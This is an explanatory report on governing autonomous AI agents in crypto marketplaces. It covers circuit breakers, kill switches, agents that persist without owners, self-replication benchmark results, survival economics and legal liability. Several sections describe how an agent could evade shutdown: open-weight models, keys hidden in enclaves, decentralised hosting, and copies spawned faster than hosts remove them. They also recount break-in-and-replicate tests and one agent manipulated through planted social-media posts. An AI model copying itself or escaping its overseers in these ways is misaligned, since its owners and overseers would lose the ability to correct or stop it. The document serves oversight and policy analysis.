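A circuit breaker automatically suspends an agent or a market when activity passes a set limit. A spending cap blocks only payments above the limit, but a breaker can take away all of the agent's permissions until someone has investigated. Allen and colleagues suggest triggering a breaker when an agent spends unusually fast or behaves differently from what it declared.

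Suppose the translation marketplace runs on smart contracts, and a popular translator normally receives 40 orders an hour. A breaker could work as follows:

1. **Trigger.** The contract counts each translator's orders over the previous 60 minutes and suspends any translator that reaches 200.
2. **Suspension.** The contract refuses new orders for that translator and holds any money it has not yet paid out. Buyers can still claim refunds.
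3. **Review.** The contract's alert goes to a reviewer, who phones the translator's registered contact. A message to the agent would be useless if a thief controlled it.
4. **Restart.** Three of five reviewers must sign to lift the suspension. If they haven't decided within 48 hours, the translator can resume at ten orders an hour.

With this breaker, a thief who tried to accept 4,000 orders in a rush would collect $100 instead of $2,000. But a patient thief could accept 199 orders an hour from late on Saturday until Monday morning and collect over $3,000, so the contract would also need a daily limit.

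False alarms could easily outnumber thefts. If the marketplace has 2,000 translators and each has an honest surge in orders once every 1,000 days, the breaker will suspend about two honest translators a day. With one real theft a month, reviewers would see about 60 false alarms for each real one and might start approving restarts without looking. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but let a thief take more.

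A competitor could also abuse the breaker by placing 200 orders for $100, taking the translator offline on its busiest day. The contract could count at most ten orders per buyer towards the limit, but the competitor could then use 20 wallets.

Some attacks are too fast for any breaker that reacts afterwards. Elem and Talmon cite flash-loan attacks, in which someone borrows a large sum, exploits a contract and repays the loan within one transaction. Elem and Talmon describe the Credible Layer, which checks transactions beforehand. A service specifies conditions that must never occur, and the operator that orders the network's transactions simulates each transaction and drops any that would cause one of those conditions. The network Linea adopted the Credible Layer in January 2026. They say that it produces no false positives, but this assumes that the conditions are right, since a badly written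 one would also block honest transactions. Users also have to rely on the operator to apply the checks.

### How a kill switch works

A person usually has to trigger a kill switch. The lending service Liqwid, for example, gave its core team a switch that needs only one signature and can halt its markets within 5 to 15 minutes if their price data fails. A separate group can also pause the markets, but four of its members have to sign.

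Designers have to build in an off switch before anything goes wrong. In November 2025, an attacker exploited a fault in the exchange Balancer. Its pools of money had originally allowed a pause only for a fixed period after launch, so that users could eventually rely on nobody being able to interfere. The attack succeeded in the older pools, where that period had expired, but the team could still pause the newer ones and contained the loss there.

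Marino and Juels recommend kill switches for contracts that agents create. The agent shouldn't decide whether to include a switch, because a hijacked agent could leave it out. The tool that publishes contracts for the agent could reject any contract without a switch that the owner controls. This wouldn't help if the agent found another way to publish contracts.

Stopping everything at once can cause damage. The lending service MakerDAO, now called Sky, had a module that could close the whole system and return users' collateral. It has since abandoned the module, which Elem and Talmon attribute to the danger of malicious use and the enormous effort of unwinding everyone's positions. In the translation marketplace, stopping everything would leave importers without leaflets they had already paid for. The switch should therefore block new orders but still let translators deliver and buyers claim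 refunds.

### The power to halt and the power to censor

Anyone who can stop a thief's agent can also stop an honest user's. A blockchain executes a validly signed pause whether the key-holder is responding to a theft, favouring a friend or obeying a government.

Stablecoin issuers already use their power to freeze funds for more than catching thieves. In April 2026, Tether froze over $344 million at two addresses on information from the US authorities, who publicly linked the addresses to Iran's central bank the next day. An issuer can therefore act before any public designation, and an importer in a country that falls out with the US might reasonably worry about paying its translators in stablecoins. Companies can also freeze tokens on their own initiative. Elem and Talmon list a case in which World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company associated with the Trump family, froze $107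 million worth of tokens belonging to the entrepreneur Justin Sun.

Criminals have good reason to target the key-holders. In October 2024, attackers compromised the devices of people who held keys for Radiant Capital, another lending service, and stole $50 million. A council paused the service across three blockchains within two hours. Someone who stole the keys to a kill switch could halt a marketplace and demand a ransom to restart it.

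Elem and Talmon express the trade-off as a cost. For each design, they add up

standing cost + Σ probability of an attack × (time to contain it × damage per minute + disruption from the stop),

where the sum covers every type of attack. The standing cost is what users lose because somebody holds the power at all, even if nobody ever uses it.

Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of an attack that drains $1,000 a minute. If a single key-holder can contain it in 30 minutes, the expected loss is 0.05 × 30 × $1,000 = $1,500 a year. If a council needs 75 minutes, the expected loss is $3,750 a year. Assuming that both cause the same disruption when they stop the system, the single key-holder is the better choice only if the extra risk of abuse costs users less than the difference, $2,250 a year.

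That risk is very hard to quantify. Elem and Talmon estimate it partly from the tone of 271 online posts about emergency interventions. The average score was +0.028 on a scale from −1 to +1. They take this as a sign that communities tend to accept interventions, but the score is practically neutral and doesn't measure what a wrongly excluded user would lose.

Containment success matters as well as speed. In the 52 cases, key-holders had a containment success rate of 38.0%, compared with 54.4% for councils and 87.8% for community votes. But there were only nine council cases and five votes, and the votes mostly dealt with recovering money after the emergency. A designer can reasonably use a small group to stop an attack and a larger one to decide what happens to the money.

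### Sharing and limiting the power

**Several key-holders.** Suppose five people hold keys to a kill switch. Each has an 80% chance of being reachable within an hour and a 5% chance of having their key stolen or misused during the year. If these chances are independent, the number of signatures required greatly affects both the chance of reaching enough key-holders within an hour and the chance that enough keys are stolen or misused to trigger the switch.

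| Signatures required | Chance that enough holders are reachable within an hour | Chance that enough keys are stolen or misused in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 22.6% |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 0.00003% |

Requiring signatures from three of the five people slightly reduces reliability but removes nearly all of the risk of abuse. The benefit is much smaller if all five work for one company or keep their keys on the same kind of device, because a single order or fault could then affect them all.

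**Different people for stopping and restarting.** A false alarm does less damage if whoever stops an agent can't also keep it stopped. Arbitrum separates these powers: its Security Council froze the ether from the Binance theft, but its token holders vote on releasing it. By early December, holders had cast 160.6 million tokens in favour, above the threshold of 150 million, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). A company of Binance's size can tolerate a wait of more than a month, but a small translator might go out of business in that time.

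**Time limits.** A pause can end automatically after 48 hours unless a larger group extends it, so that a captured council can't keep a market closed indefinitely. The larger group must also be able to stop the council from immediately pausing the market again. In Balancer's older pools, the power to pause itself expired permanently. This protects users from the key-holders, but it means no one can pause the pool if a fault is discovered later.

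**Narrow powers.** The emergency committee of the exchange Curve can stop the issue of new reward tokens but can't freeze users' deposits or withdrawals. Similarly, a translation marketplace could let its council suspend individual sellers without giving it access to their money. Elem and Talmon found that actions against a single account or feature contained problems at least as well as broader ones, and the median time to do so was slightly shorter.

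**Permissions that lapse.** An ordinary blockchain key never expires, as Hu and Fangting note, so an agent can keep spending after its owner has died or lost interest. With a programmable account, the importer could give its purchasing agent a 24-hour key and renew it every morning after checking the previous day's payments. If the importer did nothing, the agent would lose access to the money within a day.

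A person has to decide each time whether to renew the key. If a script renews it automatically, or if the agent can renew it itself, the permission never lapses. Honest agents will also stop whenever their owner is ill or on holiday, so the owner needs a deputy who can renew the key.

### Stopping every copy

An operator can run the same agent on many machines, and stopping most of the copies may not be enough. Suppose there are 20 copies on separate computers, and an attempt to stop any one of them succeeds with probability 0.95. If the attempts are independent, the chance of stopping all 20 is

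0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

The chance that at least one copy survives is therefore 64%, even though each attempt is very likely to succeed. Each attempt would need to succeed about 99.7% of the time to give a 95% chance of stopping every copy.

If the surviving copies stay where they are, a second attempt with the same success rate would bring the share of copies stopped to 99.75% and the chance of stopping all 20 to about 95%. But if a surviving copy can start new ones between attempts, there may be as many copies to stop the second time as the first.

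The copies are much easier to stop when they all depend on something one party controls. If all 20 call a language model through the same customer account, the provider can stop them by closing that account. If that attempt has a 95% chance of success, so does stopping every copy, compared with 36% if each copy had to be stopped separately with the same chance of success. A shared hosting account works the same way, and a shared wallet would at least let someone stop all their spending at once.

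Cutting off an agent's access to a model or money works only if its copies can't replace them. A copy that can switch to an open-weight model on its own machine doesn't need the provider, and one with a second wallet can keep paying its bills. If the copies run on 20 machines that belong to 20 different people, an overseer also can't stop them all by contacting one person, although the same arrangement protects an honest service from outages.

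The owner can deliberately create a shared dependency by requiring every copy to get a new permission each day before it can use the wallet or the marketplace. The owner could then stop them all by withholding the next permission, without knowing where the copies were running. Any copy with its own money and its own model could still run, but it could no longer spend the owner's money or trade in that marketplace.

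## Judging whether an agent could keep running without its owner

If an agent has its own money and its own model, cutting off everything its owner controls may not stop it. Since 2024, several blockchain projects have claimed that such agents are already running. Hosts, customers and regulators need a way to check these claims, because many of these agents still depend on someone who can switch them off.

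### Unstoppable, sovereign and self-sovereign

Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that no single party can shut down. Two other papers use similar terms with slightly different meanings.

Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, call an agent sovereign when nobody acting alone can in practice end it. The term is technical and doesn't imply that the agent rules anyone. Sovereignty in this sense comes from the infrastructure, not the model. The same agent would be partly sovereign on machines with many independent owners but not in one company's cloud, however capable it is. Hu and Rong call this resistance to being ended "infrastructural hardness" and treat it as a matter of degree.

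A program can be hard to stop without being intelligent. An ordinary smart contract, for example, has execution autonomy. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes a contract that its makers ran on an Ethereum test network in 2022. They wanted to create software that lives for itself instead of serving as a tool. The contract is simple enough that it needs no language model.

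Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, add money to the definition. Their self-sovereign agent keeps itself running by acquiring and spending resources, and it plans and acts online without people taking part in its operation. It has four properties:

- **Operational independence:** it works without a person supervising it in real time.
- **Resource autonomy:** it can obtain enough money, computing power and services to continue without a fixed sponsor.
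- **Persistence:** it can move or copy itself, so no single party can easily shut it down.
- **Adaptive capability:** it can change its methods and tools when conditions change.

An agent with no income could therefore be sovereign in Hu and Rong's sense, at least until its money ran out, but it would not be self-sovereign. Qu and colleagues describe four levels on the way to full self-sovereignty.

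| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with its sponsor's accounts and money | The sponsor, by ending the program or cancelling its access |
| 2. Self-funding | Control money and expect to earn at least what it costs to run | The host of the machine or account it depends on |
| 3. Replicating | Start copies elsewhere and pass on its keys and memory | Shutting down copies faster than new ones appear |
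| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also test and install changes to its own strategy and code | Joint action by many hosts and services |

Qu and colleagues write that today's agents typically depend on a human operator for resources, which puts them at Level 1. They regard a few blockchain agents as partly self-sovereign, but most of these have only one source of income, usually a memecoin (a token that people buy mainly to speculate). One change in a platform's policy could end that income. They acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet.

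They still consider an agent that keeps running without its owner a near-term possibility, because wallets, cloud services that accept cryptocurrency, paid online work and automatic software updates already exist. This shows that the parts are available, but not that an agent could make them work together for months without help. They also list unsolved problems, including small errors that build up during long tasks and updates that break things that used to work.

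### Five questions for an assessor

The definitions are easier to apply as questions about who controls what the agent needs.

| Question | Somebody can probably stop it if | It may outlast its owner if |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sign with its keys? | The owner can cancel the key or refuse to co-sign | Only the program itself can sign |
| Who supplies its model? | A company does, through a customer account | It runs an open-weight model |
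| Who owns its computers? | One host does, and knows which program is the agent | Many owners do, and can't see what they are running |
| Who provides its money? | The owner tops up the account | Earnings or gifts cover its costs |
| Who can change its program? | The owner or a named group can install an update | Nobody can, or only the agent can |

One answer in the middle column can be enough to stop the agent if it can't replace what it loses. Controlling the money works slowly, because an agent with savings can keep running after its income stops. Controlling updates gives the owner the most flexibility, because they can add an off switch later.

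A translation agent might have a wallet, a commercial language model and one rented server. Both the seller and the model provider can stop it, so it is at Level 1 if the seller pays the bills and at most Level 2 if the agent pays them.

An assessor shouldn't have to rely on the seller's answers. The seller can run a test copy of the agent, cut off one resource at a time and show whether the copy stops or finds a substitute. It is harder to show that a real agent won't start up again elsewhere, which one developer in the interviews below warned is technically very difficult.

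### How an enclave can keep a key from its deployer

Normally, whoever sets up an agent's wallet could keep a copy of the key. A secure enclave can prevent this:

1. The deployer publishes the agent's program and starts it inside an enclave.
2. The program generates a random private key in the enclave's protected memory. It releases only the matching public address, to which people can send money.
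3. The enclave encrypts the key before storing it. Only the approved program, running in a genuine enclave, can decrypt it.
4. An attestation shows outsiders which program is running. They can read the published code to check that it has no command for revealing the key.

Hu and Fangting explain that the deployer then can't extract the key, inspect the agent's private state or sign in its place. An agent can hold the password to a social media account in the same way.

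The enclave keeps the key secret, but whoever owns the machine can still unplug it. If they do, and no other enclave can recover the key, the agent's money is permanently stuck.

A hosting network can avoid this by keeping keys in a separate service that gives them only to approved programs. A developer interviewed for *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) described such a service, in which a single key, several signers or a blockchain vote can control updates. An assessor should find out which arrangement applies. If the deployer alone can approve a new version, it could approve one that hands over all the money, even if it has never seen the key.

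### Why people build these agents

Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people experienced in deploying decentralised agents and analysed ten recorded talks and panels. The interviewees disagreed about what a decentralised agent is. Some wanted one that nobody could edit after launch. Another pointed out that the models, and the logic linking them, weren't on a blockchain.

Their main motive was trust, because people who deposit money with an agent worry that its developer will steal the money, or sell a large holding of the agent's token and crash the price. One interviewee thought that users felt safer because "private keys are held by agents, not humans". Others distrusted companies that could edit an agent or take it over. They also had a practical reason, since an agent can carry out a community's decision at 3 a.m. without anybody having to sign.

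Language models can deceive, make mistakes or be misled by planted memories, so one developer's belief that AI systems wouldn't trick people as humans do is a poor reason to remove human control. Hu and colleagues call the result a dilemma because the arrangement that stops a dishonest developer from interfering also stops an honest one from correcting the agent. They add that a kill switch would restore the human control that the builders wanted to remove.

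The builders' solutions were less strict than their ideal. They suggested letting human "counselors" veto risky actions, letting groups of signers freeze an agent, and cutting off its data or its access to outside services.

Money is another motive. According to Hu and Fangting, people put agents on this infrastructure mainly to make money, and the principal keeps the owner's keys and collects the profit. Qu and colleagues expect developers to begin with agents that share a wallet with them or pay them part of any surplus. A developer who shares a wallet with an agent can stop it from spending by withdrawing the money, so developers who want profit may keep some control over their agents. But Qu and colleagues also argue that developers could earn more from an agent that no platform can suspend.

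The interviews are better evidence of what builders want than of how their agents perform. Hu and colleagues recruited participants through referrals and emails to known developers, and many worked for companies that sell the technology. Participants admitted they hadn't foreseen many of the problems they later had with their agents.

### Truth Terminal, tee_hee_he and Spore.fun

**Truth Terminal**, a chatbot that posted on the social network X, appeared on 17 June 2024. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, began it as a performance art project. It asked for money, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. Fans then launched a related memecoin, GOAT, whose total value peaked at about $1 billion.

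Hu and colleagues write that Truth Terminal ran its own account and wallet, but other details in their paper suggest a larger human role. Fans launched the coin and traders gave it its value. Ayrey considered creating a charitable trust whose trustees would hold the chatbot's assets and guide its development, which suggests he had considerable control over both. Truth Terminal's wealth didn't make it hard to stop because, as Hu and Rong note, X could have suspended its account at any time.

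**tee_hee_he** was the agent in a 2024 art project by the blockchain research company Flashbots, listed by Hu and colleagues as *Set The Pet Rock Free*. It ran inside an enclave, so outsiders could check which program was operating. Hu and colleagues credit it with "economic self-sustainability" but give no figures for its income or costs. People wrote the program and launched it. The enclave could prevent them from taking over the agent's X account but couldn't stop X from suspending it.

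**Spore.fun**, also from 2024, went furthest. Marvin Tong of Phala, a network that rents out enclaves, created it as a contest between agents that reproduce. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), each agent issued a token and could produce two "children" once the token's total value reached $500,000. A chart in the paper shows three generations.

In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) studied Spore.fun as an experiment in open-ended evolution, the continuous appearance of new forms. Earlier computer simulations, such as Tierra and Avida, typically produced little novelty after an initial burst. Spore.fun's agents, by contrast, were exposed to the outside world. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) explains that market prices and online attention determined which ones succeeded.

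People were involved throughout the agents' evolution, although Phala claims that it happens "without human intervention". Token holders voted on the characteristics of each child, and traders' demand determined which agents could reproduce. Outsiders could also manipulate the agents. A developer told Hu and colleagues that attackers filled one agent's social media feed with posts about "Betty's token" until the agent treated the token as its own.

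Published accounts disagree about whether anyone could stop Spore.fun's agents. Hu and Rong (2026) rate Spore.fun as close to maximally sovereign and write that even its developers couldn't end an agent. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) also describes the agents as beyond human intervention. But one of Spore.fun's developers said the team had added a kill switch, which made the server stop running an agent if the value of its token fell for two weeks.

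Both accounts could be true if the rule worked automatically and nobody could override it in a particular case. Even then, people had chosen the rule, and the agents depended on servers that applied it. An agent on Spore.fun might have kept running after its owner lost interest, but probably not after its traders did.

### Evidence that models can copy themselves

To reach Level 3, an agent has to set up working copies on other computers. Researchers have tested parts of this ability for several years and increasingly test the whole process. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) grades a model separately on whether it can create a working copy and on whether its copying persists across different computing environments. The distinction is useful because a copy that stops an hour later adds little to an agent's persistence.

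*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier evidence. Pan and colleagues (2025) gave an agent direct access to the target computer, and the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B copied itself in 70% of attempts. RepliBench, by Black and colleagues (2025), tests separate skills: obtaining resources, extracting a model's weights (its trained numerical values), installing them and staying in place. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but one success in ten tries counted as a pass. A model that succeeds on 7% of tries would score about 52% by this measure (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). RepliBench also did not test whether a model could carry out all the steps in sequence.

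The UK AI Security Institute reported that the success rate in its self-replication tests rose from about 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. It did not observe any model trying to replicate spontaneously.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole process in May 2026. Each agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, install a language model and its supporting software, and get the copy to answer requests. The table shows eight of the ten models they tested.

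| Model | Release | Attempts | Attempts without a refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 43 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 40 | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50 | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 127 | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 82 | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open-weight | 124 | 47 | 9 (19%) |
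| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 59 | 48 | 16 (33%) |

The percentages leave out refusals. Including them would reduce GPT-5.4's rate to 15% and that of the larger Qwen model to 7%. But refusals offer little protection with open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can train the model not to refuse. The Claude and GPT agents couldn't copy themselves, since their weights stay on their companies' servers, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

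In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to three more in the US, Finland and India. Each copy attacked the next machine, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. This shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed. In the controlled tests of the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% at the first machine to 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

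The tests were much easier than real conditions. Each server had one simple weakness and no defences such as intrusion detection. The login details were stored where the agent could find them. The researchers told the agent which server to attack, and the server had suitable graphics processors and enough storage. Air and colleagues think finding such a machine on the internet is probably the main obstacle. But they didn't train any model for the task, and newer models may do better.

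They also tested whether agents could replicate, not whether they would choose to, because the prompts told them to do so. The Hugging Face incident is better evidence of what agents do without such an instruction. The Hyperdimensional newsletter's *on the loose* notes that the agents in that incident neither copied their weights nor tried to obtain replacement computing power, which they might have done if they had wanted to survive a shutdown.

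An agent that can rent computers doesn't have to break into any, but none of the break-in tests measures how well an agent could pay for its copies over several months.

### A survival budget

Qu and colleagues consider an agent self-funding if its expected income at least covers its costs, including the model, tools, computers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Suppose a translation agent pays $12 a day for hosting and $30 for its model, and earns $35. It loses $7 a day, so reserves of $700 last

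$700 / ($12 + $30 − $35) = 100 days.

If the company that supplies the model halves its price, the agent's costs fall to $27 a day and it gains $8 a day. The agent can then fund itself, although its abilities haven't changed. An assessor who checked the budget only at launch would have concluded that the agent would run out of money in about three months.

At $0.50 a leaflet, the agent must translate 70 leaflets a day to earn $35. At the original prices, its reserves would last about 17 days if the marketplace suspended it and it had no other customers. A gift like the $50,000 that Andreessen sent to Truth Terminal would cover costs of $42 a day for more than three years, even if the agent earned nothing.

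An average profit doesn't guarantee survival, because a run of bad days can use up the reserves. If the daily results are independent, with an average gain of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the chance that reserves of *B* ever run out is roughly

exp(−2μ*B*/σ²).

With μ = $8 and *B* = $700, this is about 1% if σ is $50 but 33% if σ is $100. An agent that earns its money from memecoin trading would probably have very uneven income, so it would need much larger reserves than a translator with regular customers.

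The costs in this example are realistic. Air and colleagues put the rent for a processor that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. The larger Qwen model needs two processors of a more powerful type, which together cost $120 to $192 a day.

The income is more doubtful. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week, or $29 a day, by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, but the source is a LinkedIn post by the agent's builder. They also cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test in which the AI agent Manus completed only 2.5% of real freelance projects to a professional standard. Newer agents may do better, but $35 a day would still be unusual on today's agent markets. By Ling and colleagues' count, most payment addresses in Coinbase's catalogue had earned less than $10 in total.

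Researchers have also begun to build the need for money into experiments. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) surrounds a language model with separate processes for memory, perception and evaluation, and gives the system a budget that works like a metabolism. Qu and colleagues want benchmarks that measure an agent's income and costs together.

### When paid copies outnumber shutdowns

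Qu and colleagues expect a group of copies at Level 3 to persist if new ones start faster than hosts can shut down old ones. An agent that pays its own costs can start copies only as fast as it can fund them. If each new copy needs $280 for setup and initial reserves, an agent that nets $8 a day could fund one every 35 days without using its savings. If hosts shut down each copy after 20 days on average, the group would shrink.

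Even a group that grows on average can die out early. If copies act independently, the chance that a group starting with *n* copies eventually disappears is

(shutdown rate / copying rate)ⁿ.

If an agent's copies start three new ones for every two that hosts shut down, a line that begins with one copy has a two-thirds chance of dying out. With five copies, the chance falls to 13%. Overseers therefore have a much better chance of stopping the agent if they act while there are few copies.

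An agent that breaks into computers doesn't pay rent for them, so these financial limits don't apply. Air and colleagues estimate that each copy in their tests took 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. Real attacks would fail far more often than those in the tests, but ten days leaves a lot of time for further attempts.

### Can hosts and model providers still switch it off?

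Sceptics reply that every agent runs on somebody's computer and most call somebody's model. This describes most agents so far. One developer told Hu and colleagues that most agents collapse when they lose their data feeds or access to outside services. Truth Terminal needed the social network X, and the agents on Spore.fun needed a server that would stop running them if their tokens lost value for long enough.

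Open-weight models weaken part of this reply. A model provider can close a customer's account, but it can't disable a copy of a model that people have already downloaded. An agent running on such a copy may earn less if its model is worse than the best commercial ones. A stronger open-weight model needs more expensive hardware, and if that hardware rents for $120 a day, the translation agent would have to sell 240 leaflets a day to cover the rent.

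Decentralised computing networks make an agent harder to shut down, because it can rent machines from many owners and pay in cryptocurrency. Hu and Rong point out that if the agent runs inside enclaves, the machines' owners can't see what they are hosting. Each of them can still unplug their own machine, but they may not know that they should.

These networks may have far fewer active machines than they list, as Wu's figures suggest, and some depend on token subsidies that may end. If an agent relies on a single network to find machines, receive payments and pass on keys, that network's operators could have more power over the agent than the owner of any machine it runs on. An assessor should therefore check who can change the network's software or refuse a customer.

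Qu and colleagues answer sceptics by arguing that central control affects how common self-sovereign agents become, not whether they can exist. That is probably right, but their number matters a great deal to an overseer, who could investigate three such agents one by one but not 30,000. Qu and colleagues add that even a few could do serious harm, as early malware did.

The answers to the five questions can change while an agent is running. An agent may switch from a commercial model to an open-weight one, and a gift or a price cut can remove its need for an owner's money. A host or marketplace that has approved an agent should repeat the assessment after any change of model, key arrangement or hosting network, and whenever the agent starts paying for more computers than its work requires.

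## Assigning responsibility and making the rules

A host that finds an agent with no owner can switch off its own machine, but people the agent has already harmed still need a person or company that can pay. Suppose a translation agent writes 50 mg instead of 5 mg in a medicine leaflet, the importer prints it, and a patient falls ill. The patient would probably turn to the importer first, and the importer would then look for somebody to share the cost.

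| Party | What it could have done | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's principal, who sells translations | Had a person check medical texts | The software made the mistake |
| The developer of the agent software | Added a program to compare every number with the original | The seller chose which jobs to accept |
| The model provider | Warned customers about errors in dosages | It supplied a general-purpose model |
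| The hosting company | Shut the agent down after an earlier complaint | It couldn't see the text |
| Holders of the marketplace's tokens | Voted for stricter admission rules | None of them ran the agent |

If the seller is a registered company, that company is an obvious place to start when assigning responsibility. Wu notes that existing rules can assign responsibility to a company that deploys an agent. The EU's AI Act, for example, divides duties between providers, who put an AI system on the market, and deployers, who use it in their work. A company is still a deployer even if its agent pays in stablecoins or has its ratings on a public blockchain.

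Such duties are much harder to enforce against an anonymous developer whose agent runs on strangers' computers, and Wu regards that case as unresolved. Hu and Fangting also include the makers of secure enclaves among the parties who share responsibility, and say that none of these parties can see inside the agent or stop it.

### The test of who runs the service

US financial regulators have faced a similar problem since the early years of cryptocurrency. In 2013, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) distinguished people who use virtual currency from "exchangers" and "administrators". As Allen and colleagues recount, FinCEN classified only exchangers and administrators as money transmitters, businesses that accept money from one person and pass it on to another. Money transmitters have to register with FinCEN and take steps against money laundering.

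In May 2019, FinCEN applied this distinction to particular kinds of business, including wallet providers, payment processors, cryptocurrency vending machines and decentralised applications, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Another law firm, Debevoise (2019), advised that the owners or operators of some decentralised applications might have to register. According to CryptoNewz (2019), FinCEN applied the same reasoning to decentralised applications as to the vending machines. If an application transmits money, the rules apply to "the dapp, the owners/operators of the dapp, or both".

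The vending machine's owner can't avoid registering by arguing that no employee handles the sales, and the same argument would probably fail for an agent's owner. But a program can't fill in a registration form or pay a fine, so FinCEN can enforce the rule only if it can find an owner or operator.

In the translation marketplace, an importer that pays for its own translations is a user, even if an agent signs the payments. A company that collects importers' money and passes it to translators looks much more like a money transmitter, though it might qualify for one of FinCEN's exemptions. If a smart contract holds the money instead, a regulator would probably ask who set up the contract, who can change it and who receives the commission.

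This test determines who must register and check for money laundering, but not who compensates the patient. Its advantage is that it depends on what people do, so a company can't escape it simply by calling its service decentralised.

### The Tornado Cash cases

Tornado Cash is a mixing service on Ethereum. Users put coins into its smart contracts and withdraw them to a different address, which makes them hard to trace. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on it in August 2022. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* (2026) reports the authorities' claim that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019, much of it linked to North Korea's Lazarus Group.

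A group of users challenged the sanctions, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them on 26 November 2024. Levin, McDonald and colleagues, in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, say the central point is that smart contracts nobody can change are not "property" under the sanctions legislation. The law firm BCLP explains that the service's founders had permanently given up control of the mixing code, so nobody could exclude anyone else from using it. BCLP doubts that the ruling would protect the many decentralised organisations that keep some control of their services.

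The Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet*. In March 2026 the Treasury acknowledged in a report to Congress that people can use mixers for legitimate financial privacy.

None of this ended the criminal case against Roman Storm, one of the founders. In August 2025, a jury convicted him of conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury couldn't agree on two more serious charges. According to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* (2026), one alleged that he knowingly helped criminals hide over $1 billion, and the other that he kept operating the service after the Treasury sanctioned it.

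Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and she heard arguments in April 2026. Crypto Valley Journal reports that the judge asked the prosecutor whether creating Tornado Cash was itself a crime. He said no, but suggested that maintaining it could be. The prosecution argued that Storm had deployed and updated the service and collected millions in fees while knowing that sanctioned hackers used it. According to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* (2026), the defence replied that updating a lawful service for ordinary users didn't make Storm an accomplice of the criminals who also used it.

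The judge didn't rule that day, and prosecutors asked for a retrial on the other two charges in October 2026. Her ruling and the result of any retrial would matter far more than remarks at a hearing, so developers should check the docket before relying on the case. The government's position isn't consistent either. After the verdict, a Justice Department official said that writing code without bad intent is not a crime, and that the department would bring no new cases over truly decentralised services that only automate transactions between users.

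A Dutch court took a harsher view of Tornado Cash itself, which it considered a tool for criminals by its nature and design. In May 2024 the court convicted another of the service's developers, Alexey Pertsev, of laundering $2.2 billion and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. A developer whose code complies with US policy could therefore still face prosecution elsewhere.

The law is clearer when a mixer has an ordinary operator. In September 2026, another federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the mixer Bitcoin Fog. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the court found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough.

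For human developers in the US, legal risk seems to grow as they go from publishing code to running, updating and profiting from a service that they know criminals use. Making a contract unchangeable may protect the contract from sanctions, but it doesn't protect the people behind it from prosecution for their other actions. Developers therefore have an incentive to give up control early, which may reduce their legal risk but leaves victims without the person best placed to stop the harm.

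### What the cases leave open for agents

Money-laundering charges depend heavily on what the accused knew. If an owner tells an agent to increase its funds and the agent publishes a mixing contract on its own initiative, the owner may have known nothing about it. Hu and Fangting describe a worse possibility, from work by Joshua Krook, in which an agent plans a crime and hires people online to carry out small parts of it. None of these people knows the whole plan, and the agent can't have criminal intent in law.

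Once somebody has told the owner what the agent is doing, the owner's position looks much more like Storm's. An owner who then keeps the agent running, updates it and takes its profits would find it hard to claim ignorance. A marketplace can therefore make responsibility clearer if it requires a contact address for each agent and records when it sends a complaint there.

It is also unclear how far fraud law protects agents' owners when someone tricks their agents. In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million from trading bots on Ethereum in 12 seconds. They used eight bait transactions to get the bots to buy certain tokens, then replaced the bait with sales of those tokens. UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* (2026), which relays a CoinDesk report, says that a federal judge acquitted them on 16 November 2026.

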